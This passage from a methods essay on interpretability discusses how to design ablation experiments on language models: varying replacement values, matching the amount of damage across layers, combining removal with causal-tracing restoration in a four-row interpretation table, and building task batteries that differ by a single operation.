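Repeating the ablation with several replacement values can reveal spoofing. A layer that ranks high with zeros, average values, values from other prompts and an optimal constant is a better candidate for the capability's location than one that ranks high only with zeros. The ranks need not agree exactly, because the methods remove different information. If the losses differ a lot, comparing replacement values computed on prompts that share a format with values computed on prompts in different formats would show whether the layer carries general information about the format.

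Ablations should do the same amount of damage at each depth. The J-space ablations didn't, because their stronger settings covered more layers and removed more directions. Gupta and colleagues matched damage across models by zeroing heads in order of importance and, when whole heads didn't reach the target, partly reducing the output of the last one. Their measure, the direct contribution to the answer, would work poorly for comparing early and late layers, because early layers contribute mostly through the layers after them. An experimenter could instead match the size of the change to the residual stream and plot lost performance against that size for every layer. If ablating layer 15 does more harm than ablating layer 8 at every strength, the result doesn't depend on which strength was chosen. The experimenter could then hold the later components that respond to the ablation at their values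 from the intact model, which would show how much damage self-repair was hiding.

Removing a component should go together with restoring it in a run where the experimenter has damaged the input, as in causal tracing. The two tests fail in different ways, so their combination is more informative than either result alone:

| Removing the component | Restoring it in a damaged run | Likely explanation |
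|---|---|---|
| Harms the answer | Brings the answer back | The model needs it, and it carries enough information by itself |
| Harms the answer | Has little effect | The model needs it together with other components |
| Has little effect | Brings the answer back | Another component can do the same job |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | It plays no part, or it has a backup and also depends on other components |

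Even the result in the first row doesn't show whether a component computes an answer or relays it, so the choice of tasks matters as much as the ablation. Testing a wide range of tasks can reveal universal heads and other components that every task needs, if the tasks are all scored the same way, because a written answer is easier to disrupt than a choice from a list.

The battery should also include tasks that differ by a single operation. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running whole games. An experimenter could give a language model the same pairs of numbers in separate tasks that ask it to add them, repeat one or name the larger. If, after an ablation, the model could no longer add the numbers but could still repeat and compare them, a failure to pass the numbers along would no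 longer explain the loss.
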